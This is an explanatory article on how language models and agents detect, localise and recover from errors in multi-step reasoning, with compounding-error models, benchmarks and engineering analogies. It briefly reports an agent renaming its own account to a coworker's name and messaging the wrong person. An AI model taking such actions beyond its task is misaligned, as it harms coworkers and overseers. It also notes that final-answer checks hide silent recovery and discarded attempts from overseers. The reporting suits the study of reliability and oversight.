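# Stop or recover? How AI models handle errors in multi-step reasoning

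## What are the ways of handling an error?

When a step in multi-step reasoning goes wrong, a language model or the software around it can stop and report the problem, start over, return to an earlier step, or correct the mistake and continue. The choice matters most when steps build on one another, because later steps then use the wrong result as input.

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes probabilities for each new token from its context, meaning the question plus the text it has already produced, and the software uses those probabilities to pick a token. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before it gives an answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives better performance as the main reason for doing this, and adds that another model can then read the written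 reasoning and look for faults.

Reasoning models are language models trained to reason at length, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and training then makes the successful attempts more probable. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, made the method widely known. In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer gets the same reward as one with no errors.

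Whatever the model writes stays in the context unless something removes it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) puts this in a line of notation:

sᵢ ~ π(· | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The model samples step i from its distribution π, given the problem x and all the steps before it. The formula doesn't mark earlier steps as true or false, so the model may go on to use a wrong number as if it were right. There is also some evidence of a broader effect. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which success fell once the context contained the model's own mistakes.

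### Dependent chains and first errors

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, 15 of the pens are broken, and it sells the rest for £2 each. How much money does the shop take? There are 96 pens, 81 of them good, so the answer is £162.

This is a dependent chain because the subtraction uses the result of the multiplication, and the price uses the result of the subtraction. If the model writes that 12 × 8 is 86, it then gets 71 good pens and a price of £142. Both later calculations are done correctly, but their results are wrong because they depend on the 86. The multiplication is the first error, and its effect on the later results is called error propagation.

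Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest numbered step in which the model commits to a false claim, whether about the problem, the physics or mathematics it needs, or the model's own previous reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error. For example, a model makes no error if it starts by pricing the pens per box, at £16, sees that the broken pens make this awkward, and goes back to counting single pens. Pricing a box at £18 would be an error, even if the model then dropped the approach. A missing justification does not make a step false if the claim is plausible.

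The rule is harder to apply than it looks. In a pilot for that study, six annotators marked solutions to difficult physics questions. Their pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a solution contained an error, but only 0.434 on which step the error began in. Of the issues they discussed, how to treat exploration caused the most disagreement. In the main study, physicists and a pair of debating language models worked separately. When both the physicists and the models named a step, they chose the same one about half the time. Any score for locating the step where an error begins is therefore somewhat uncertain.

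Other researchers look instead for the step whose correction would have saved the attempt. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared this step with the earliest harmful deviation in failed runs of agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and databases. In 37 of 88 runs, the earliest harmful deviation came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. A language model traced the earliest deviations, so the exact count is uncertain, but the two steps clearly can differ in long runs, although they are the same in the pen problem.

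Dealing with an error involves three tasks, which Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates as follows:

- Detection: given the problem and a solution, judge whether the solution is right. (£142 is wrong.)
- Localisation: given a wrong solution, find the step where the first error occurs. (It is the multiplication.)
- Correction: produce a new solution that reaches the right answer. (96, 81, £162.)

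Li counts a solution as containing an error only if its final answer is wrong. This makes scoring easier but misses solutions that reach the right answer despite a false step. Yeadon and colleagues labelled the steps and the answer separately for this reason. Of their 237 solutions, 130 had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step.

### Six policies

Take the pen problem at the point where the text already reads 86 and 71.

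In **halting**, the model stops, reports that the count of pens does not check out, and gives no price. In **escalation**, the model stops in the same way, and the problem then goes to a person or another system. Both require only that the error has been detected, even if no one has found the bad step yet.

A **restart** discards the attempt and poses the problem again. With luck, the new chain runs 96, 81, £162. This too requires only detecting the error, but it works only if the slip does not recur. A language model does not normally repeat itself exactly, because, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out, re-running a task samples a different output. A rare arithmetic slip may well vanish on the second try, but a misreading of the question that the model tends to make every time probably will not.

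**Backtracking** returns to a point before the error and continues differently. In this example, the error is in the first calculation, so the model can keep little beyond the plan (count, subtract, price). If the error were in the subtraction, the model could keep the correct count of 96. Unlike a restart, backtracking depends on locating the error. A model that goes back only as far as the subtraction will take 15 from 86 and get 71 again.

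In **forward repair**, the model leaves the wrong step in place and adds a correction after it: "Correction: 12 × 8 is 96, so 81 pens are good, and the shop takes £162." The model also has to correct every result that depended on the error. If it changes 86 to 96 but leaves the 71 alone, it still ends at £142. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* includes forward repair in its account of a solution, which allows three types of step: an ordinary step, one that flags the previous step as wrong, and one that supplies the corrected version.

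In **silent recovery**, the model makes an error and never corrects it in the text, but still gives the right answer. In the example, the model writes 86, then 71, then gives the answer as £162, even though 71 × 2 is 142. The right answer must have come from something other than the written steps. Yeadon and colleagues list several ways to be right without a valid argument, including a memorised answer, a lucky guess and an error whose effect cancels out. Their 24 solutions, about one in ten, are the closest thing to a count of such cases, though some may have acknowledged the error later.

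| Policy | Kept | Discarded | What an overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | The failed attempt, if the system logs it | Any answer | An open report of failure |
| Escalation | The problem, and the attempt if the system passes it on | The model's own answer | A request for help, then someone else's answer |
| Restart | The problem | The whole attempt | One clean chain, unless the system also shows the abandoned one |
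| Backtracking | Steps before the chosen point | The error and what followed it | A chain with a visible return, or a clean one if the system deletes the dropped branch |
| Forward repair | Everything, the wrong step included | Nothing | The slip and its correction together |
| Silent recovery | Everything, with the wrong step uncorrected | Nothing | A right answer that does not follow from the steps above it |

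An overseer here is a person or monitoring model that must judge whether to rely on the work. If the overseer checks only the £162 answer, four of these policies look the same. Reading the steps can reveal a silent recovery, but if the steps shown contain no errors, the overseer can't tell how many attempts came before them.

A model that writes "let me start over" has not restarted in the sense used here, because the old attempt is still in its context and can influence what comes next. Only the software around the model can remove that text. Likewise, only the software can remove a branch that the model abandons when backtracking. If the branch stays in the context, backtracking becomes harder to distinguish from forward repair.

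Deleting the 86 removes the error when the problem exists only in text, but an agent's mistakes can also change things outside the text. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different person, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's text to an earlier point would leave the account renamed. In *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a recovery system chooses an explicit point to return to, keeps the progress that the error did not affect, and handles outside effects separately, because they need their own counter-actions.

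Pakhomov and colleagues tested two ways of editing an agent's history after an error. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task, edited the history, and had another model continue. The first edit kept the error and added a truthful note that identified it and gave the right value. The second model then got 66% of the remaining targets right, against 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. The other edit rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value all along, while the wrong one remained in the plan. Success then fell to 44%, from 50% with the history unchanged. The two edits differ in honesty, but also in who seems to be speaking and whether the wrong value stays visible, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. It still gives a reason to be wary of removing an error from the text when its effects remain.

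### The older engineering vocabulary

Engineers had names for most of these policies decades before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between a fault (the cause of an error), an error (the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure) and a failure (when the service delivered departs from the correct one). In the pen problem, the 86 is the error, whatever in the model produced it is the fault, and the failure occurs when the shop receives the figure of £142.

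A fail-stop system, in their terms, is one that fails, to an acceptable extent, only by halting. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) argued for building software from "fail-fast" modules along these lines. Each module checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and if anything is wrong, it signals failure and stops to contain the damage. Another copy can then retry the operation. In the error logs Gray examined, from several dozen systems, only one software fault in 132 recurred on retry. The rest depended on temporary conditions, such as unlucky timing.

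Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) distinguish two ways for a system to continue after an error. Backward recovery, or rollback, returns the system to an earlier state that its designers hope is free of error. Forward recovery tries to make further use of the state that was just found to be wrong. Restart and backtracking are forms of backward recovery, while forward repair is a form of forward recovery. Avižienis and colleagues add that a system can combine the two, rolling back first and then trying forward recovery if the error persists.

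The classic device for rollback is the recovery block, introduced in a 1975 paper (Randell and Xu, 2025, *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*). It was meant to handle errors caused by leftover design flaws as well as occasional hardware malfunctions, according to the paper's reprint (Randell, 1978, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*). A recovery block runs one algorithm and then an acceptance test. If the test fails, the system restores the state it had on entry and runs a second algorithm, preferably one designed independently. In an example from Randell and colleagues, a program normally tries a fast update of some data and, if that fails, a slow but sure one. If the slow update also fails, the program comes close to halting and only issues a warning that it has not applied the update.

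Silent recovery is roughly like fault masking, which *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell) describes as recovery without explicit detection. For example, three modules might compute the same result and take a majority vote, so that an error in one module doesn't reach the output. Simple masking like this can hide a gradual loss of the redundancy it depends on. The comparison is only rough because engineers plan that redundancy, whereas nobody planned the silent recovery that put £162 under a 71.

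The analogy fails most seriously over detection. Randell and colleagues wanted checks to be based only on the specification of what the system should do, and to be independent of the system itself, because otherwise a single fault can affect both the work and the check. A language model often checks its own work. When it rereads "12 × 8 = 86", it uses the same network that produced the 86, with the 86 already in its context. It may well catch this error, because the product is easy to recalculate. But if it had misread "£2 each" as £2 a box, it could repeat the misreading when it checks and accept the result. Backtracking has the same weakness, because a model working alone has to judge which of its earlier steps are sound, whereas a recovery block resets to a saved state.

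Conventional software also has this problem. Randell and colleagues mention a stock-control program that cannot guard against valid but incorrect data. The problem is more pervasive in language models because so much of what they carry from one step to the next is meaning. Wang and colleagues observe that an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact even when the item is wrong.

Asking a second copy of the model to check the work catches only some errors. Avižienis and colleagues warn that identical copies can cope with faults that come and go, but that a persistent design flaw calls for separately designed ones. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* quotes Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that the surest check on a calculation was to have "separate and independent computers" (people, at the time) repeat it, preferably by different methods. A proof checker or a well-made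 test suite can do a similar job for a language model, where the problem allows one.

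## How does one wrong step spoil the rest?

A chain of reasoning longer than the one in the pen problem has more steps where a first error can occur, and usually more results that depend on the wrong step. Reliability falls with length at a rate that depends on how often the model makes an error, how often it corrects the error in time, and whether an error already in the text makes further errors more likely.

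### A chain with no recovery

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever came before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance that two steps are both right is p × p, and for n steps it is

P(success) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, all three steps of the pen problem are correct 97% of the time. A chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

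To find how long a chain can get before success drops to some rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the formula gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. For an 80% success rate, these fall to 22 and 223 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable chain ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

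The pessimistic reading is better known. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model is autoregressive if it produces each token from the ones before it. LeCun's e is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. On a later version of the slide, LeCun (2024) added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

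According to Sinha and colleagues, this calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects itself. The independence assumption is explicit in the version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether the systems people actually run meet the assumptions.

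Whether one wrong step spoils the answer also depends on what counts as correct. A model that has written "12 × 8 = 86" has already failed if every token has to be right, but if only the final price has to be right, the model can still correct the mistake and reach £162.

### Adding repair to the model

Let e = 1 − p be the error rate per step, and suppose that the model repairs a share r of its errors before any later step uses them. Only the remaining errors spoil the chain, so the failure rate per step falls from e to

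e(1 − r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the failure rate is 0.001 per step, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. At r = 0.99, the 50% length is about 6,900 steps. The chance of success still falls exponentially with length, but slowly enough that long tasks can become practical.

The condition "before any later step uses them" is hard to meet. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave models mathematics problems with false information from the user, and found that corrections made early in the reasoning did most to limit its spread. When a model corrects an error late, it has to undo more of the results that depend on it.

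A model that reviews its work can also replace a right step with a wrong one. If it does this to a share f of its correct steps, the failure rate becomes roughly e(1 − r) + f. With f at 0.005, the 693 steps in the example fall to about 116. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluations of self-correction record spoiled correct answers as well as repaired errors.

Miranda describes another kind of recovery, in which an error that survives one step can still be repaired at a later one. The chain is either on track or off it. At each step it leaves the track with probability e, or returns to it with some probability c. Over a long run, the chance of being on track then settles at

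c / (c + e)

instead of falling towards zero. With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1 it settles at about 91%. This is a reasonable picture of a model working with a proof checker, which rejects a bad step however late it comes and lets the model try again. It is a poor picture of an agent that has already renamed its account and messaged the wrong person. Miranda proposes fitting both models to data on success and length, as a hypothesis to test and not as a result.

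### Errors that make further errors more likely

The assumption of a constant error rate can also fail, and Sinha and colleagues built a task to show how. They give the model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task only requires the model to repeat an easy step many times, without planning or outside knowledge.

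They score task accuracy and turn accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. If a model has 40 where it should have 50, and adds 7 to get 47, the turn counts as correct even though the total is wrong. Simple error propagation therefore doesn't lower turn accuracy, but new mistakes do.

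The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were close to perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each task separately, so the errors came mainly from keeping the total up to date.

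Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which would not happen if p were constant. Models might get worse as the context gets longer, or their earlier mistakes might lead them to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length does some harm. It fell further when the history contained more errors, although the length had not changed. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

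They suggest that earlier errors lead to more errors because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text. A series of right answers is likely to continue with another right answer, but a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more plausible. Larger models are better at matching their context, which may be why size did not help. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but got worse as the share of errors rose.

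Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of a flawless run, because the context contains no mistakes until the first error. Only length and similar effects can lower that chance. After the first error, self-conditioning adds new mistakes to the one already being carried forward. A system that relies on repair then has more mistakes to fix and may be less able to fix them.

The Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning when they ran in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons:

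- Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim at completing the task, and less inclined to continue whatever pattern the context contains.
- The software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may think about each new turn more independently.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect of earlier errors on later steps in the Gemma3 models, so writing out steps is not enough by itself. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped Gemma3-12B keep going for longer, and shorter windows worked better. But the task was to keep a running total, which is an unusually convenient case because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. Cutting the history may work less well for a proof, which can depend on a lemma from 200 steps earlier.

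Asking models to recheck the total on every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

The task is artificial, as the authors acknowledge. They also reviewed labelled agent failures on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of them looked like self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the main experiment, because they were interpreting why runs had failed and did not control the histories.

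### When a wrong value simply persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and recognise codes that had come up before. The record count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two machines, while errors in recognising repeated codes became roughly six times as frequent after step 200. A single p would average over parts that fail in different ways.

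Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count now went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine and rarely recovered. Any effect on copying and adding was too small to distinguish from no effect.

In a follow-up, Serval changed one count in the model's history to 10 more than the true value and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting up from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong even though each increment was correct. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to it, typically after one step.

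The reminder also counteracted the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, with 19 failures. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four then kept the right count to the end, and five showed no visible effect. The planning agents that Pakhomov and colleagues tested also benefited from a truthful note about an error, but Serval's results suggest that one note may not be enough when a long history contains the wrong value.

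Serval tested only one small model on a trivial counter, which limits how far the result generalises. The reminders also came from a program that knew the true count, and a real system would need a trustworthy source for that information.

### Learners that never see their own mistakes

Researchers in robotics and control worked on a closely related problem before large language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver almost never leaves the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of how to get back into it. If the program makes one small mistake, it can end up in a position that wasn't in the recordings, where it is likely to make another.

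Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put an upper limit on how many steps a learner is expected to get wrong when it imitates an expert. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, measured in situations that the expert visits. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every remaining step goes wrong too. A mistake at the start of a run of T steps then spoils about T steps, while one near the end spoils very few. Weighting each possibility by its probability, the expected number of wrong steps grows with εT². With ε = 0.001, the worst case averages about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 20, four times as many, in a run of 200.

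Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, changed how the learner gets its data. The learner acts, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it actually reached, and the program trains on those labels as well. Over many rounds it therefore sees its own mistakes along with the right way to continue from them. The extra cost then grows with

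uTε

where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to length. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the cost is quadratic again. Training on recoveries helps only where recovery is possible.

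Both results are upper limits on the expected penalty for bad steps, whereas pⁿ is the chance of having no bad steps. They are still relevant to language models, because a model that learns to predict the next token of existing text gets other people's words as context, not its own errors. Sinha and colleagues point out the similarity and mention a 2015 proposal to address the problem with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model trained on its own attempts does encounter situations that follow its own mistakes, which fits the result for the Qwen3 thinking models. But a reward for the final answer doesn't give it the right next step, as the expert's labels do, so the 2011 guarantee doesn't apply.

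### What long tasks imply

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced a way to measure the length of real work tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) noticed that the early data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

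Ord changed position in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate fell with task length for every model. Agents did better on very long tasks than a half-life would predict, and worse on short ones. This pattern alone does not show that agents recover from errors.

The data can't support that conclusion either, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half 1%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 30 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the average risk is about 1.5%, even though the risk within each task never changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curves are compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, and that many of them also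 fit a constant rate.

Zhao learns more about the failure rate from repeated runs of the same task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice on a task is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If the rate rises during the task, succeeding on the longer task is harder than succeeding twice on the shorter one. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that the rate was neither constant nor falling, but in the newer release this depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even a rising rate might mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does. So we can't yet tell much from the shape of these curves about whether agents recover from errors.

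The longest task horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose each minute of human work contains one step that could ruin the task. In the no-recovery model, a one-hour horizon means a fatal error about once in 87 steps, and a 27-hour horizon means one in about 2,300. If the agent writes 100,000 tokens during a 27-hour task, the rate per token must be even lower, at most about seven fatal errors per million.

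None of this contradicts pⁿ, which can match any single horizon if e is small enough. But it is strong evidence against the prediction LeCun drew from pⁿ, since these models still write one token at a time. The fatal error rate was largely fixable, although reinforcement learning and tools are big changes in their own right. The horizon doesn't show how much of the gain came from making fewer errors and how much from repairing more of them. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes, METR's measure counts an agent's own recovery during a run, so it reflects only the combined rate e(1 − r).

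The exact time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a minute of human work does not correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty.

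METR's long horizons also come from tasks where a program can check the result, which may make it easier for an agent to notice its own errors. Models did worse on the update's tests of judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal figures from two AI companies. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

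## Can models tell that a step is wrong?

A model can't deliberately repair an error, or stop because of one, unless something detects it first. Apart from lucky recoveries, the repair rate r therefore can't exceed the share of errors detected. A test of detection also needs correct solutions, to measure false alarms, because a model that called every solution wrong would catch every error but reject all of its right answers.

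### Two findings from 2023

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of these gains to outside help. In two of the earlier studies, the software compared each answer with the known solution and ended the review as soon as the answer was right, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

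Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct themselves without using the known answers to decide when to stop. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the known answers to decide when to stop, it scored 97.5%. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62% to 36.5% after two reviews. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time on GSM8K, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

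Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors separately from fixing them. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 with the first logical error marked. The tasks are simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing a series of brackets in the right order. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the right location (or correctly reported no error) only 52.9% of the time. Ambiguity can't explain much of the models' failure, because on the four tasks that people labelled by hand, annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly, unlike those who marked physics solutions for Yeadon and colleagues.

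To test correction, Tyen and colleagues removed the first wrong step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and finish the solution. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model went back to a random step. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

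### Later scores on the same test

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) showed that BIG-Bench Mistake became much easier for reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of solutions for which each model chose the right location. Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft, 14 billion parameters), QwQ-32B (Alibaba) and gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) are open reasoning models, while o3 (OpenAI) is closed.

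| Task | GPT-4, whole solution at once | GPT-4, best of three prompts | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
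| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

Von Recum and colleagues used the first GPT-4 column, which averages 40% against 84% for o3. But Tyen and colleagues had also asked GPT-4 about one step at a time, with and without written reasoning. Taking its best result on each task, which favours GPT-4, raises its average to 58%. The improvement from GPT-4 to o3 is then large for arithmetic and brackets, and almost nothing for tracking shuffled objects.

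The benefit of training a model to reason also varied by task. Two Qwen3 models of the same size, one with thinking and one without, both scored about 76% on arithmetic, but on word sorting the thinking model scored 50.8% and the other 2.8%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored only 25% on logical deduction, below both GPT-4 scores.

Still, the general claim that language models can't find reasoning errors is out of date. Models newer than o3 may well do even better, although the test has been public since 2023 and some models may have trained on it.

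### Other people's errors and one's own

PaLM 2 made all the errors in BIG-Bench Mistake, so the scores above show how well models find errors in another model's work. They may do worse with their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained it. In the other, the software placed it in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

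1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches £162 in 80% of attempts when the user wrote that 12 × 8 is 86, but in only 20% when the same error is in its own reply. The blind spot is then 1 − 20/80, or 75%.

Some models have a blind spot for their own errors: they fail to correct a mistake in their own reply that they would correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average in the open models, which suggests that they often could have corrected the error but didn't. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors in a user's message.

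Tsui attributes this to training data. The typical example in several ordinary training sets contained no words like "Wait" or "However", while typical examples in two sets of reasoning-model output contained 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets cut its blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a more basic cause in how models generate text.

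The planted errors probably exaggerate the problem, because the model would not have made many of them itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and when these were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Passing work to a second copy of the model, so that the errors come from outside, may therefore help less than one would expect from the 64.5%. This fits the older engineering warning that identical copies share their design flaws.

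In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on nine models with a stricter measure. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning. For each experiment, they kept 30 tasks in which the model failed to correct the claim unprompted. They then asked the model to check its work. In some versions, they first repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

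Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected false arithmetic claims that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% of them when the software also presented them as memories. Repeating the claims in a user's message raised the rejection rate from 40% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating them inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so how the claims were labelled mattered more than repeating them. Reasoning models had less room to improve, because the open model gpt-oss-20B already rejected 77% of the claims without relabelling and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them in a small test.

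However, the measure counts only explicit rejections. Much of the apparent failure in these tests was silent recovery, since models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Relabelling made no significant difference to final answers there, but the label can affect answers in other cases. On problems it had originally solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a planted false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside.

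### Detection and correction come apart

Li tested whether models that detect more of their errors also correct more of them. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. For each solution with a wrong answer, the models had to say whether it was right and, in a separate task, check and correct it, with or without a hint about where the error was.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
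|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. Presumably, solving the problem again sometimes produced a right answer even when the model would not have called its first answer wrong. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but corrected relatively few. Its detection rate is hard to interpret because Li measured detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that tends to call every solution wrong would also score well.

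DeepSeek-Chat solved the most problems, 94% compared with 66% and 70% for the other two models, but corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. When the models classified their own mistakes, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. Li's explanation is plausible, since the problems a strong model still gets wrong are likely to be hard. But DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate is based on only 30 errors, of which it corrected 5, giving a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35%. GPT-3.5's interval, 20% to 34%, lies inside that range, so the difference in their correction rates may be due to chance.

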